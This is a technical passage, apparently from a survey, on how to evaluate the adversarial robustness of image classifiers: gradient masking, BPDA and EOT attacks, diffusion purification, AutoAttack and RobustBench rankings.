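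Huang and colleagues also took images that had survived 200 steps on five of the encoders and attacked them with 500. None of the 478 images with shortfall and drift both below 0.3 failed, while 79 of the 283 with both above 0.7 did (27.9%). When only one of the two was high, the failure rate was between 7% and 10%. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of drift, because the images with high shortfall and drift also tended to have little margin left. On one encoder, among images with similar slack and a similar difference between drift and shortfall, the low-drift group again survived more often (91.7% against 33.3% after 200 steps), but the groups had only 12 and 18 images.

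### What a loss curve can miss

Durgule asked whether other records of an attack reveal how robust a network is. The study used one small network design and one dataset, Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small grey pictures of clothing. One network learned from ordinary images and two from a mixture of ordinary and attacked images, with ε set to 0.1 for one and 0.2 for the other. Robust accuracy after 20 steps and three restarts was as follows:

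| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacked images, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Attacked images, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average losses of 0.388 and 0.440 at the last step. But their accuracies at an ε of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%, so Durgule concluded that loss curves do not reliably distinguish strong models from weak ones.

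The evidence is weaker than it looks because Durgule recorded the loss curves at an ε of 0.1. The two networks also had similar accuracies at that limit, 72.98% and 75.26%, so the curves matched the results of the attack that produced them. The 60-point gap appeared only when the attacker could make changes twice as large. The study does show that a low, flat loss curve at one perturbation size doesn't indicate how robust a network is at a larger one.

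More surprisingly, average gradient alignment at the first step was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 but 0.198 for the more robust network trained at 0.2. A smooth, steady attack path is therefore not a sign of robustness. Durgule found that the step at which each image first failed separated the networks most clearly. This is partly by construction, because the distribution includes the images that never fail, and their share is close to robust accuracy. The study ran no attack longer than 20 steps, so it could not test whether any of these records predict later failures, as drift did for Huang and colleagues.

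### When a short attack is good enough

On strongly defended models, short attacks have given results much closer to those of long ones. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) cut AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40 when testing adversarially trained models from the RobustBench rankings. The scores were about half a point higher than the published ones. Wang argued that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early and extra steps rarely break robust ones, so the shorter attack misses only some borderline images.

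Wang also left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, so this was not a controlled test of the number of steps. When a score is near 70%, the result on a random quarter of the 10,000 images can easily differ from the result on the full set by 1.5 points in either direction, so we can't tell how much of the half-point difference came from the shorter attack. But a drop of more than 50 points, like ViT-B/16's, would have been obvious.

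Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also used 40 steps, with PGD and a margin loss. They estimated that this gives accuracies about 1 point higher than AutoAttack's, with much less compute. That error hardly affects their main purpose, following broad trends across many models, but it would matter for a claim to a new record. Their best model beat the previous record by only 3 points, and they used the full AutoAttack for that comparison.

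Huang and colleagues included four adversarially trained encoders, and survival did not fall for any of them between 10 and 200 steps. These encoders had a median slack 4 to 39 units higher than ordinary encoders with the same architecture, so only very large drift could have broken them at the limit of 0.25. At a larger limit they would have less slack, and the number of steps could matter.

A short attack may also be enough to compare models if it overestimates their robustness in much the same way. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared two types of image network using PGD, first with single runs and then with three random restarts. The restarts raised the attack success rate on both types but did not change which was more vulnerable. Comparisons between attacks can be less stable. In *Enhancing Output Diversity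 Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), one attack found more errors than another on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at up to about 200 steps, but fewer from 400 steps on.

A tester can check whether a short attack is adequate for a model by running a much longer one on some of the inputs that survive it. If 300 randomly chosen survivors all withstand the longer attack, it would probably break fewer than about 1% of the rest. The tester has to repeat the check for each model, since DINO ViT-S/16 would come close to passing it and ViT-B/16 would fail badly. The short attack is useful only for saving the tester time, because, as Carlini and colleagues pointed out, hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

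## When surviving an attack is mistaken for a built-in defence

Suppose a new classifier keeps 75% accuracy under a long attack with many restarts. Its designers may conclude that something in the design protects it. The score fits that explanation, but it also fits several others:

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Errors that really are further from the images | Different kinds of attack roughly agree, gradient attacks find the most errors, and accuracy falls to the level of guessing as ε grows |
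| Masked gradients | An attack that ignores the gradients, or repairs them, finds more errors |
| Randomness in the model | Averaging the gradient over many random draws finds more errors |
| A software fault in the test | The attack fails even on a model with a known error |
| A badly chosen attack setting | More steps, longer steps or another loss finds more errors |

Several of these can be true at once, and only the first is a defence against every attacker. Carlini and colleagues warned that attacks very often fail only because the tester made a correctable mistake in applying them.

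### Three ways to spoil a gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences whose design inevitably causes gradient masking, so that the errors remain but attacks can no longer find them by following the gradients. They described three kinds of *obfuscated gradients* and a way to overcome each.

*Shattered gradients* come from operations that have no usable slope, such as rounding. For example, a defender could round both inputs to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score in the earlier classifier, which outputs "yes" when 2a − b − 0.6 is positive. At (0.5, 0.2), a tiny change to either input leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from that point.

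Rounding has made the classifier less robust, even though the defence looks perfect. With an ε of 0.06, an attacker can move the input to (0.44, 0.26), which rounds to (0.4, 0.3) and scores −0.1. Without rounding, the classifier would withstand every change of that size, because the nearest input it misclassifies is about 0.067 away.

The remedy is *Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation* (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model to get its answer but replaces the problematic operation with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. Many defences clean up an image without changing it much, so the simplest stand-in returns the image unchanged. If the defended model computes f(g(x)), where g is the cleaning step, the attacker uses the gradient of f at g(x). In the rounding example this gradient is (2, −1), which leads the attacker directly to the error.

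Athalye and colleagues found that the attacker has to use the real operation when computing the network's output and the stand-in only when computing the gradient. Using the stand-in for both made the attack far weaker or useless. BPDA often needs more steps because each one is slightly wrong.

*Stochastic gradients* come from models that make random choices each time they run. The gradient from one run may therefore belong to a version of the model that never recurs. Attackers can deal with this by averaging the gradient over many runs before each step, a method called *Expectation over Transformation* (EOT). Suppose a pixel's true slope is 1 and the randomness adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single run then gives the right sign 58% of the time, compared with 84% for an average of 25 runs and 98% for an average of 100.

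*Vanishing and exploding gradients* come from defences that pass an image through a long loop of computation. The gradient is then a product of many slopes. A hundred slopes of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred slopes of 1.5 to about 4 × 10¹⁷.

An attacker can get around such a loop by *reparameterisation*, which means searching over a different variable. Suppose the loop g replaces each image with the nearest image that a generator network can produce. The attacker writes the image as h(z), the generator's output for an input z, and searches over z for an adversarial example close to the original image. A perfect loop leaves the generator's images unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then needs only the gradient of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier, and doesn't have to differentiate through the loop.

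### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these remedies on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's designers had set. Some of the results were:

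| Defence | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from patches of clean ones | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves each image towards a more probable one) | 46% | 9% |

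The designers of the random-resizing defence had considered an attack over many more random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) made such an attack practical. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce the defence's accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack on an image as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials. The designers of another randomised defence had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at each step reduced that defence's accuracy to 0%.

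The partially broken defence was Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generator. Reparameterisation found adversarial examples among the generator's images that would defeat a version of the defence that searched perfectly for the nearest image. The real Defense-GAN searches imperfectly, so it altered the adversarial examples and the attack failed. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of images. Some of the remaining 55% accuracy therefore comes from the flaw in the defence's search.

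Masking can also undermine adversarial training. Adversarial training alone gave about 50% accuracy, but combining it with thermometer encoding gave only 30% at the same perturbation size. Athalye and colleagues explained that the encoded network had trained against a weak attack, so it didn't learn to resist a strong one.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, but even that method can mask gradients. Carlini and colleagues noted that training against a weak attack can produce a network whose gradients point in unhelpful directions near each image. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Li and colleagues found similar masking in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against robustness. It occurred at some settings of the batch size, the learning rate and the weight that controls this balance.

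A tester therefore can't clear a training method once and trust every model made with it. Talluri also built an automatic screen for masking and reported that 92% of the configurations it flagged were masked, but that figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screen misses.

### Warning signs, and a defence that showed none

An attack with more information or more freedom should do at least as well as one with less. Athalye and colleagues listed five results that break this rule and therefore suggest masking:

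- A single step finds more errors than many steps.
- A black-box attack finds more errors than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger ε does not produce more errors.

The thermometer-encoding results contained a sign that the designers' white-box attack was too weak before anyone built a new one. That attack left 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples made on a different network left only 67%. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network showed the same sign under the l2 limit, where Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, found many errors that PGD had missed.

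Carlini and colleagues recommended making much the same comparisons image by image. If a gradient-free attack breaks many images that a gradient attack could not, gradient masking is likely, even when the two attacks' overall success rates look normal. They also stressed that passing their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness, since a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences fail at least one.

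Researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of the five signs as proof that a defence was free of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that showed none of the five signs but still relied on masking. The defence, parametric noise injection, adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add during adversarial training.

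Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. Under ten steps of PGD at an ε of 4/255, the network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy and one with noise kept 60.60%. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network less robust. All 16 noisy networks, including six of a different design, did worse than their noise-free counterparts under this averaged version of PGD.

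The five signs can miss this problem because the noise weakens the gradients without making them useless. On the same noisy network, accuracy was 71.24% under ordinary FGSM and 60.60% under ten steps of PGD. The extra steps made the attack stronger, as expected, even though both attacks were weaker than they could have been.

(Popovic and colleagues relied on the published checks of the original defence and trained new networks for their own attacks. Strictly, then, the two halves of the counterexample come from different models.)

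The noisy network still scored 44.50% under attack, far better than an undefended network would. That robustness came from adversarial training, which both networks had. To credit a component with robustness, a tester has to compare the model with an otherwise identical one that lacks that component, and attack each as strongly as possible.

### Planting an error for the attack to find

The warning signs compare attacks with one another, so they can miss a fault that weakens all of them. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct check, which is to put a known error into the model and see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the tester does the following:

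1. Sample some points well inside the allowed region and at least one on its edge.
2. Pass them through every layer of the network except the last, leaving those layers unchanged.
3. Train a new last layer to put the inner points, including the original image, in one class and the edge points in another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this two-class model, starting from the original image.

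Every edge point is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should succeed on nearly every image. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. Because the test means little if guessing can pass it, they also measured how often random sampling succeeded with about the same number of tries.

They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, each of which had already been broken by a stronger attack or later was. Eleven evaluations failed. In one of these, the attack found the planted error only 4% of the time because of a software fault. The designers had not frozen the network's batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using statistics from the data, so the model behaved differently under attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found every planted error,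 and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

Another defence used a detector to reject suspicious images, but its designers tested it with an attack that tried to fool only the classifier. A new attack on both the detector and the classifier reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. For one, the test was too easy, since random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the designers had aimed the attack away from the network's predicted label instead of away from the correct label, so when the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The planted test could not reveal this mistake because its two-class model classifies every image correctly before the attack begins.

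Four attacks broke the real defence but failed the planted test. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that even stronger attacks might exist. The planted errors may also have been harder to find than the real ones, a risk they acknowledged. Since all 13 defences were weak, the study can't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a robust model. Passing the test is therefore necessary evidence that an attack works, but it isn't proof.

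### Purification by diffusion models

A *diffusion model* is a network trained to turn random noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. Some defences use one to "purify" an image. They add noise to drown out the attacker's changes, remove the noise with the diffusion model, and give the result to an ordinary classifier. Supporters argue that the output will look like a natural image, so the attacker's changes should not survive.

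Purification combines random choices with a long loop, both sources of obfuscated gradients. Computing exact gradients through the loop also takes a lot of memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) gave these as the reasons AutoAttack fails against purification defences.

Testers therefore used approximate gradients. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most designers considered BPDA the strongest white-box attack available. But its simplest form assumes that the cleaning step barely changes the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this assumption holds fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression but not for diffusion models, which noticeably alter even clean images.

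The designers of DiffPure, one of the first of these defences, used another approximation, which later researchers judged flawed. *ADBM* (2024) added that a later test with full gradients had used too few steps or random draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combined exact gradients with averaging and found that DiffPure was less robust than its designers claimed.

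Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in all the earlier programs for computing exact gradients. In some, for example, rounding made the program use slightly different time steps when computing the answer and the gradient. They wrote a corrected version and attacked 256 CIFAR-10 images at an ε of 8/255. They scored DiffPure in two ways, using ten random purifications of each image:

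| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy if one error in ten counts as a failure | Accuracy by majority vote of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.06% | 91.02% |
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| Exact gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% |

The first score is very strict because the attack could run for 100 steps and stop at the first error. It might get 1,000 purifications of an image and its altered versions, so even a rare error would probably turn up. This score is right for an attacker who can resubmit freely, as a spammer often can, but less suitable for a login system that locks people out after a few tries.

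The majority vote is a better test of whether purification itself removes errors, because the attacker has to fool most of the ten purifications at once. By this measure, accuracy was 33 points lower with exact gradients than with BPDA, while the sampling margin on 256 images is only about 6 points. BPDA's poor gradients had therefore hidden many errors.

The measured robustness of MimicDiffusion, a later defence, depends heavily on how errors are scored. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Kassis and colleagues explained that standard software does not compute gradients through this guidance by default, so the original attack had no meaningful direction to follow. After they corrected this, accuracy fell from a reported 92.67% to 2.73% when a single error in 128 purifications counted as a failure, and to 25.78% by majority vote.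 The majority-vote figure better indicates how much the missing gradient had inflated the original result.

Researchers disagree about whether averaging gradients is enough to attack purification. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that averaging can mislead the attack, and proposed concentrating on the purifications that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues ran this method with their corrected gradients. It left DiffPure with 38.28% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 39.45% for the standard attack, a difference of three images. On another purifier it did worse than the standard attack, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8%. The corrected gradients seem to have mattered more than the choice of purifications.

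Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes over larger areas of the image. It reduced accuracy to 3.13% or less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even when predictions were decided by majority vote. But the attack limits changes with a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm, so it uses a different threat model. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that an attack outside a defence's stated limits can be informative but does not refute the original claim.

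A newer purifier, *TARO* (2026), kept 90.10% accuracy under this attack, while two standard purifiers fell to 0%. But the attack predates TARO, so this score alone can't show whether TARO has removed the errors or only made them harder to find.

### A claim of robustness from oscillating neurons

Some researchers hope to get robustness from a network's design, without adversarial training or purification. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports "natural" robustness in networks that have random weights and are trained to spread their sensitivity evenly over all the pixels. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim for networks of oscillators.

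Each oscillator works like a small arrow that turns over several steps in response to the image and to neighbouring arrows. Habibi and colleagues argued that if an attack disturbs some of the arrows, their neighbours can pull them back into line. They first trained the network to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then to classify images. Their main evidence is a comparison on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8/255:

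| Network | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (ResNet-50) | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| Ordinary network with predictive training | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| Oscillators without predictive training | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| Oscillators with predictive training | 86.81% | 76.63% |

The oscillators start in random positions, so Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models. This version runs two gradient attacks, and in this test it averaged 20 gradients at each step. A network with fixed starting positions still kept 76.81% accuracy under attack, so random starts are unlikely to explain the result.

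Habibi and colleagues made several other checks. Increasing PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowered accuracy from 79.80% to 76.10%. Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses no gradients, left accuracy at 81.81%. They noted that a white-box attack such as PGD is expected to lower accuracy more than a black-box one, and that the reverse would be a classic sign of masking.

Another of their results shows that sign. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and gave them to the oscillator network, whose accuracy fell to 70.59%. This attack used no information about the oscillators, yet it caused more errors than one with full access to the network. The same thing happened under an l2 limit of 0.5, where accuracy was 78.52% on transferred examples and 82.11% under 100 steps of PGD. Habibi and colleagues acknowledged that the AutoAttack score is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive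 attacks might lower it.

Square Attack's failure is weak evidence against gradient masking here, because Carlini and colleagues found that gradient-free attacks tend to do badly on randomised models. The network with fixed starting positions would have allowed fairer tests, including the standard version of AutoAttack, but Habibi and colleagues reported only its score against the randomised version.

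The transfer result also weakens the claim about predictive training. It raised accuracy by 11.65 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.54 points under the transferred examples (from 67.05% to 70.59%). Some of the gain under AutoAttack may come from gradients that are harder to follow. The claimed lead over earlier randomised defences also disappears, since the best of them, DiffPure, had a reported score of 71.29%. Kassis and colleagues have since brought that score down much further.

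Bender and colleagues suggested that high white-box accuracy with fair black-box accuracy points to a mixture of masking and real improvement. The oscillator network fits that description, but its black-box score is only an upper bound, because the attack examples were made on ResNet-50, a very different network. Examples made on a closer match might lower the score further.

Habibi and colleagues did not report a planted-error test, an attack designed for the oscillators, or results at larger values of ε. Results at larger ε would show whether accuracy eventually falls to the level of guessing. Their training runs also varied widely. Two networks listed with identical settings kept 75.85% and 30.13% accuracy under attack.

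When each arrow turned in two dimensions, the network kept 76.63% accuracy under attack. With four dimensions, its accuracy on ordinary images rose to 92.06%, but its accuracy under attack fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conjectured that the extra dimensions let an attacker's changes escape the pull of neighbouring oscillators. Alternatively, the two-dimensional network may have errors just as close to its images as the four-dimensional one does, but mask its gradients so that the attack doesn't find them.

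A tester could help decide between them by making adversarial examples on the four-dimensional network, where gradients clearly work, and testing the two-dimensional one on them. If accuracy collapsed, the two-dimensional network had those errors all along. If accuracy stayed near 70%, the design would have survived a harder test than the one with ResNet-50, although an attack built for the two-dimensional network might still find more errors.

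## Standard sets of attacks and the rankings they produce

Readers cannot rank two defences by their published scores if the designers used different attacks, because the higher score may only reflect a weaker attack. Carlini and colleagues had written guidelines for testing defences, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could get misleading results. Croce and Hein blamed the lack of a test that works on new defences without adjustment, so they created *AutoAttack*, a set of four attacks that uses the same settings for every image classifier.

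### The four attacks

The first two attacks use *Auto-PGD*, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed region, and shortens them when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
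- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the best loss has not improved since.

Each time the attack halves its step size, it resumes the search from the best image so far. For example, if only 15 of the first 22 steps (68%) raised the loss, the step size drops from 2ε to ε. The checks come at fixed fractions of the run, so a longer attack explores for longer before its steps shrink. The tester chooses only the number of steps.

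Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 of them. Most of the exceptions were defences with masked gradients, where PGD did best with steps of 2ε. Croce and Hein suggested that PGD with such long steps works like a random search.

The two Auto-PGD attacks differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, which can stall on a very confident network. The other is based on the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR):

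DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_w is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. If the logits are 8, 6 and 3 and the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives the same loss, −200/500. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because using the second-largest would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, leaving the attack no gradient to follow.

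AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, with one run of 100 steps for each of the nine most likely wrong classes. This form replaces z_w with the target's logit and z₃ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, so it needs at least four classes.

The third attack, *Fast Adaptive Boundary* (FAB), is a minimum-norm attack, meaning it looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the correct class and a target class. It approximates this boundary as flat near the current image. It also makes nine targeted runs. The fourth is Square Attack, the random search that uses no gradients, with a limit of 5,000 queries.

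AutoAttack runs the four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The amount of computation therefore depends on the defence. Scionis and colleagues measured it in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one. AutoAttack used about 200 queries per image on a defence with 0% robust accuracy and about 7,000 on one with 71%.

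Croce and Hein chose such different attacks because each can fail badly on some network. The table gives the accuracy that each attack left on four CIFAR-10 defences:

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| A new training loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
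| Jacobian regularisation (trains the network's gradients to look like natural images) | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all (passes on only the strongest signals in each layer) | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on the k-winners network, where FAB found no adversarial examples, but the weakest on the Jacobian network. The DLR attack was the most dependable, coming within 12 points of the best single attack on every deterministic network in the study.

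### Published scores under the same test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 deterministic models, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their designers had published. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The remaining model scored 0.03 points higher than published, but its designers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. All nine randomised models also scored lower than published, under a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients.

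Some of the smaller drops may be sampling error, because a few of the original papers used only part of the test set. The large drops changed the ranking. Among the CIFAR-10 defences tested at 8/255, the two highest published scores were 68.7% and 66.9%. AutoAttack reduced them to 36.45% and 26.93%, well below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' older network. The defence with the third-highest published score, 62.5%, fell only to 59.53% and moved into first place.

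### The RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench* turned AutoAttack into a public ranking. Its organisers rerun the test themselves, and they ask designers for a public paper and a copy of the trained model. They exclude three kinds of defence:

- networks whose gradients are mostly zero, for example because they round their inputs
- networks that make random choices
- networks that run an optimisation loop each time they classify an image

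These are the usual sources of obfuscated gradients. The organisers argued that no standard test works reliably on them, so each one needs an attack built for it. They accepted that the exclusions could bias the ranking, but preferred that to listing scores that might be far too high.

AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of defences that meet these rules. The k-winners network's score fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the organisers gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one. They had noticed Square Attack finding many errors that the gradient attacks had missed, which is a classic sign of masking. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result.

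RobustBench's organisers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. The leaderboard lists the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack score and ranks models by the lower figure. As of December 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model at an l-infinity limit of 8/255, trained by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

The best known figures matter most where someone has added a new component to an existing network:

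| CIFAR-10 model | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| A 2023 adversarially trained network | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| A 2021 adversarially trained network | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| The same with a neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

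*MeanSparse* replaces internal signals that are close to their average with the average itself. This flattens the gradient there, much as rounding does. When attackers used BPDA to get around this, the apparent gain in robustness disappeared. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 42.66% for the original network and 44.78% for the version with MeanSparse, but the adapted attack reduced the second figure to 42.25%.

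A *neural ODE* is a layer that transforms its signals by solving a differential equation. To break it, attackers made adversarial examples on the original network and transferred them to the network with the neural ODE.

In all three CIFAR-10 pairs, the added component raised the AutoAttack score but not the best known score. This removes the evidence that the components help, but it doesn't prove that they do harm, because both figures in each pair are upper bounds and a new attack could lower either. The leaderboard flags the neural ODE's score as possibly unreliable, but not the scores of the MeanSparse models. The automatic warning depends on Square Attack finding errors that the gradient attacks missed, so it can't detect errors that all four attacks miss.

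The highest ImageNet score listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) in July 2026 was 62.12% at an l-infinity limit of 4/255, for a network with 78.80% accuracy before any attack. This AutoAttack score may overstate the network's robustness, because the network uses MeanSparse, which lost between 2.2 and 3.1 points in each of the three cases above once someone adapted the attack. Bunzel also noted that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better defences may exist that nobody has submitted.

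### What robust models give up

RobustBench doesn't list how accurate a similar network would be without defensive training. Bunzel looked up this figure for 184 of the 186 defended models on four of its leaderboards. The comparison with the best ordinary classifier gives a much larger gap, because that classifier often has a newer design or more training data:

| Leaderboard | Average robust accuracy | Accuracy lost against the same or a similar design | Accuracy lost against the best ordinary classifier |
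|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 53.44% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 76.36% | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 32.12% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 46.69% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

It is fairer to compare each robust model with an ordinary network of the same design, but Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 models and used a related network for the other 94. With only the exact matches, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points and the others hardly change. These figures may still understate the loss, because many of the leading robust models trained on tens or hundreds of millions of extra synthetic images, while the ordinary networks mostly trained on the standard set.

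### Robust accuracy as a curve

A single score also depends on the ε the tester used. Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting robust accuracy over a range of ε, which is easy to do with minimum-norm attacks.

Scionis and colleagues built a test around these curves, using a definition from AttackBench, an earlier benchmark that ranks individual attacks. For each image, they take the size of the smallest successful change found by any attack in a given pool. The curve drawn from these sizes is the *attack frontier*, the lowest robust accuracy that the whole pool can demonstrate at each ε.

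Suppose two attacks find these distances on three correctly classified images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Attack B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Frontier | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The frontier reaches zero at an ε of 0.07, so the comparison stops there and counts A's 0.10 as 0.07. The area under each curve is then the average distance, which is 0.050 for A, 0.053 for B and 0.047 for the frontier. An attack that found nothing would have an area of 0.070. The *Attack Optimality Index* measures how much of the possible reduction an attack achieves:

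index = (area with no attack − area for this attack) / (area with no attack − area for the frontier)

A scores 86% and B scores 71%. Together they would score 100%, since each found the smallest change on at least one image.

Scionis and colleagues used the index to decide which attacks to combine. Their program starts with an empty set and keeps adding the run that raises the index most per extra query, until it reaches its query limit. They built sets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image using 17 defences, then compared them with AutoAttack on 13 others. AutoAttack works at one ε at a time, so they ran it at ten values of ε for each model and joined the results with straight lines.

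The new sets did better on whole curves than at the single ε that AutoAttack was designed for. The table shows on how many of the 13 defences they did at least as well as AutoAttack:

| Norm | Whole curve, with 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries | Usual ε, with 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 8 / 12 / 13 | 2 / 7 / 10 |
| l2 | 12 / 12 / 12 | 13 / 13 / 13 |
| l-infinity | 9 / 10 / 10 | 4 / 5 / 5 |

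(The l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.)

At the usual l2 limit, robust accuracy measured with the 12,000-query set was on average 1.5 points lower than with AutoAttack, but the large differences were on models trained against a different norm. On the four models trained against l2 changes, the two tests never differed by more than 0.1 points, so the new set would barely change the scores on an l2 leaderboard. At the usual l-infinity limit, AutoAttack was on average 0.2 points stronger and used fewer queries.

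The whole-curve comparison probably favours the new sets because they come from the same pool of attacks that defines the frontier. AutoAttack is outside that pool, and the comparison does not count errors that AutoAttack finds but the pool missed. Many of the differences are also below half a point, small enough that drawing straight lines between ten measurements could affect the result.

### Why a score near 100% leaves the true gap unknown

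On the 13 new defences, the 12,000-query sets had an average index of 98.94% under l1, 99.56% under l2 and 99.57% under l-infinity. The index compares the sets only with the best result of known attacks, so the true minimum distances could be much smaller even when the index is close to 100%.

In the three-image example, suppose someone invents an attack that breaks image 3 at a distance of 0.03. The frontier then reaches zero at 0.05, and attack A's index drops from 86% to 60%, although A's own results haven't changed. If every attack in the pool has the same weakness, an attack can score 100% and still miss most of the errors. Scionis and colleagues acknowledged that all the attacks in their pool follow gradients, so the frontier is unreliable for defences that mask gradients.

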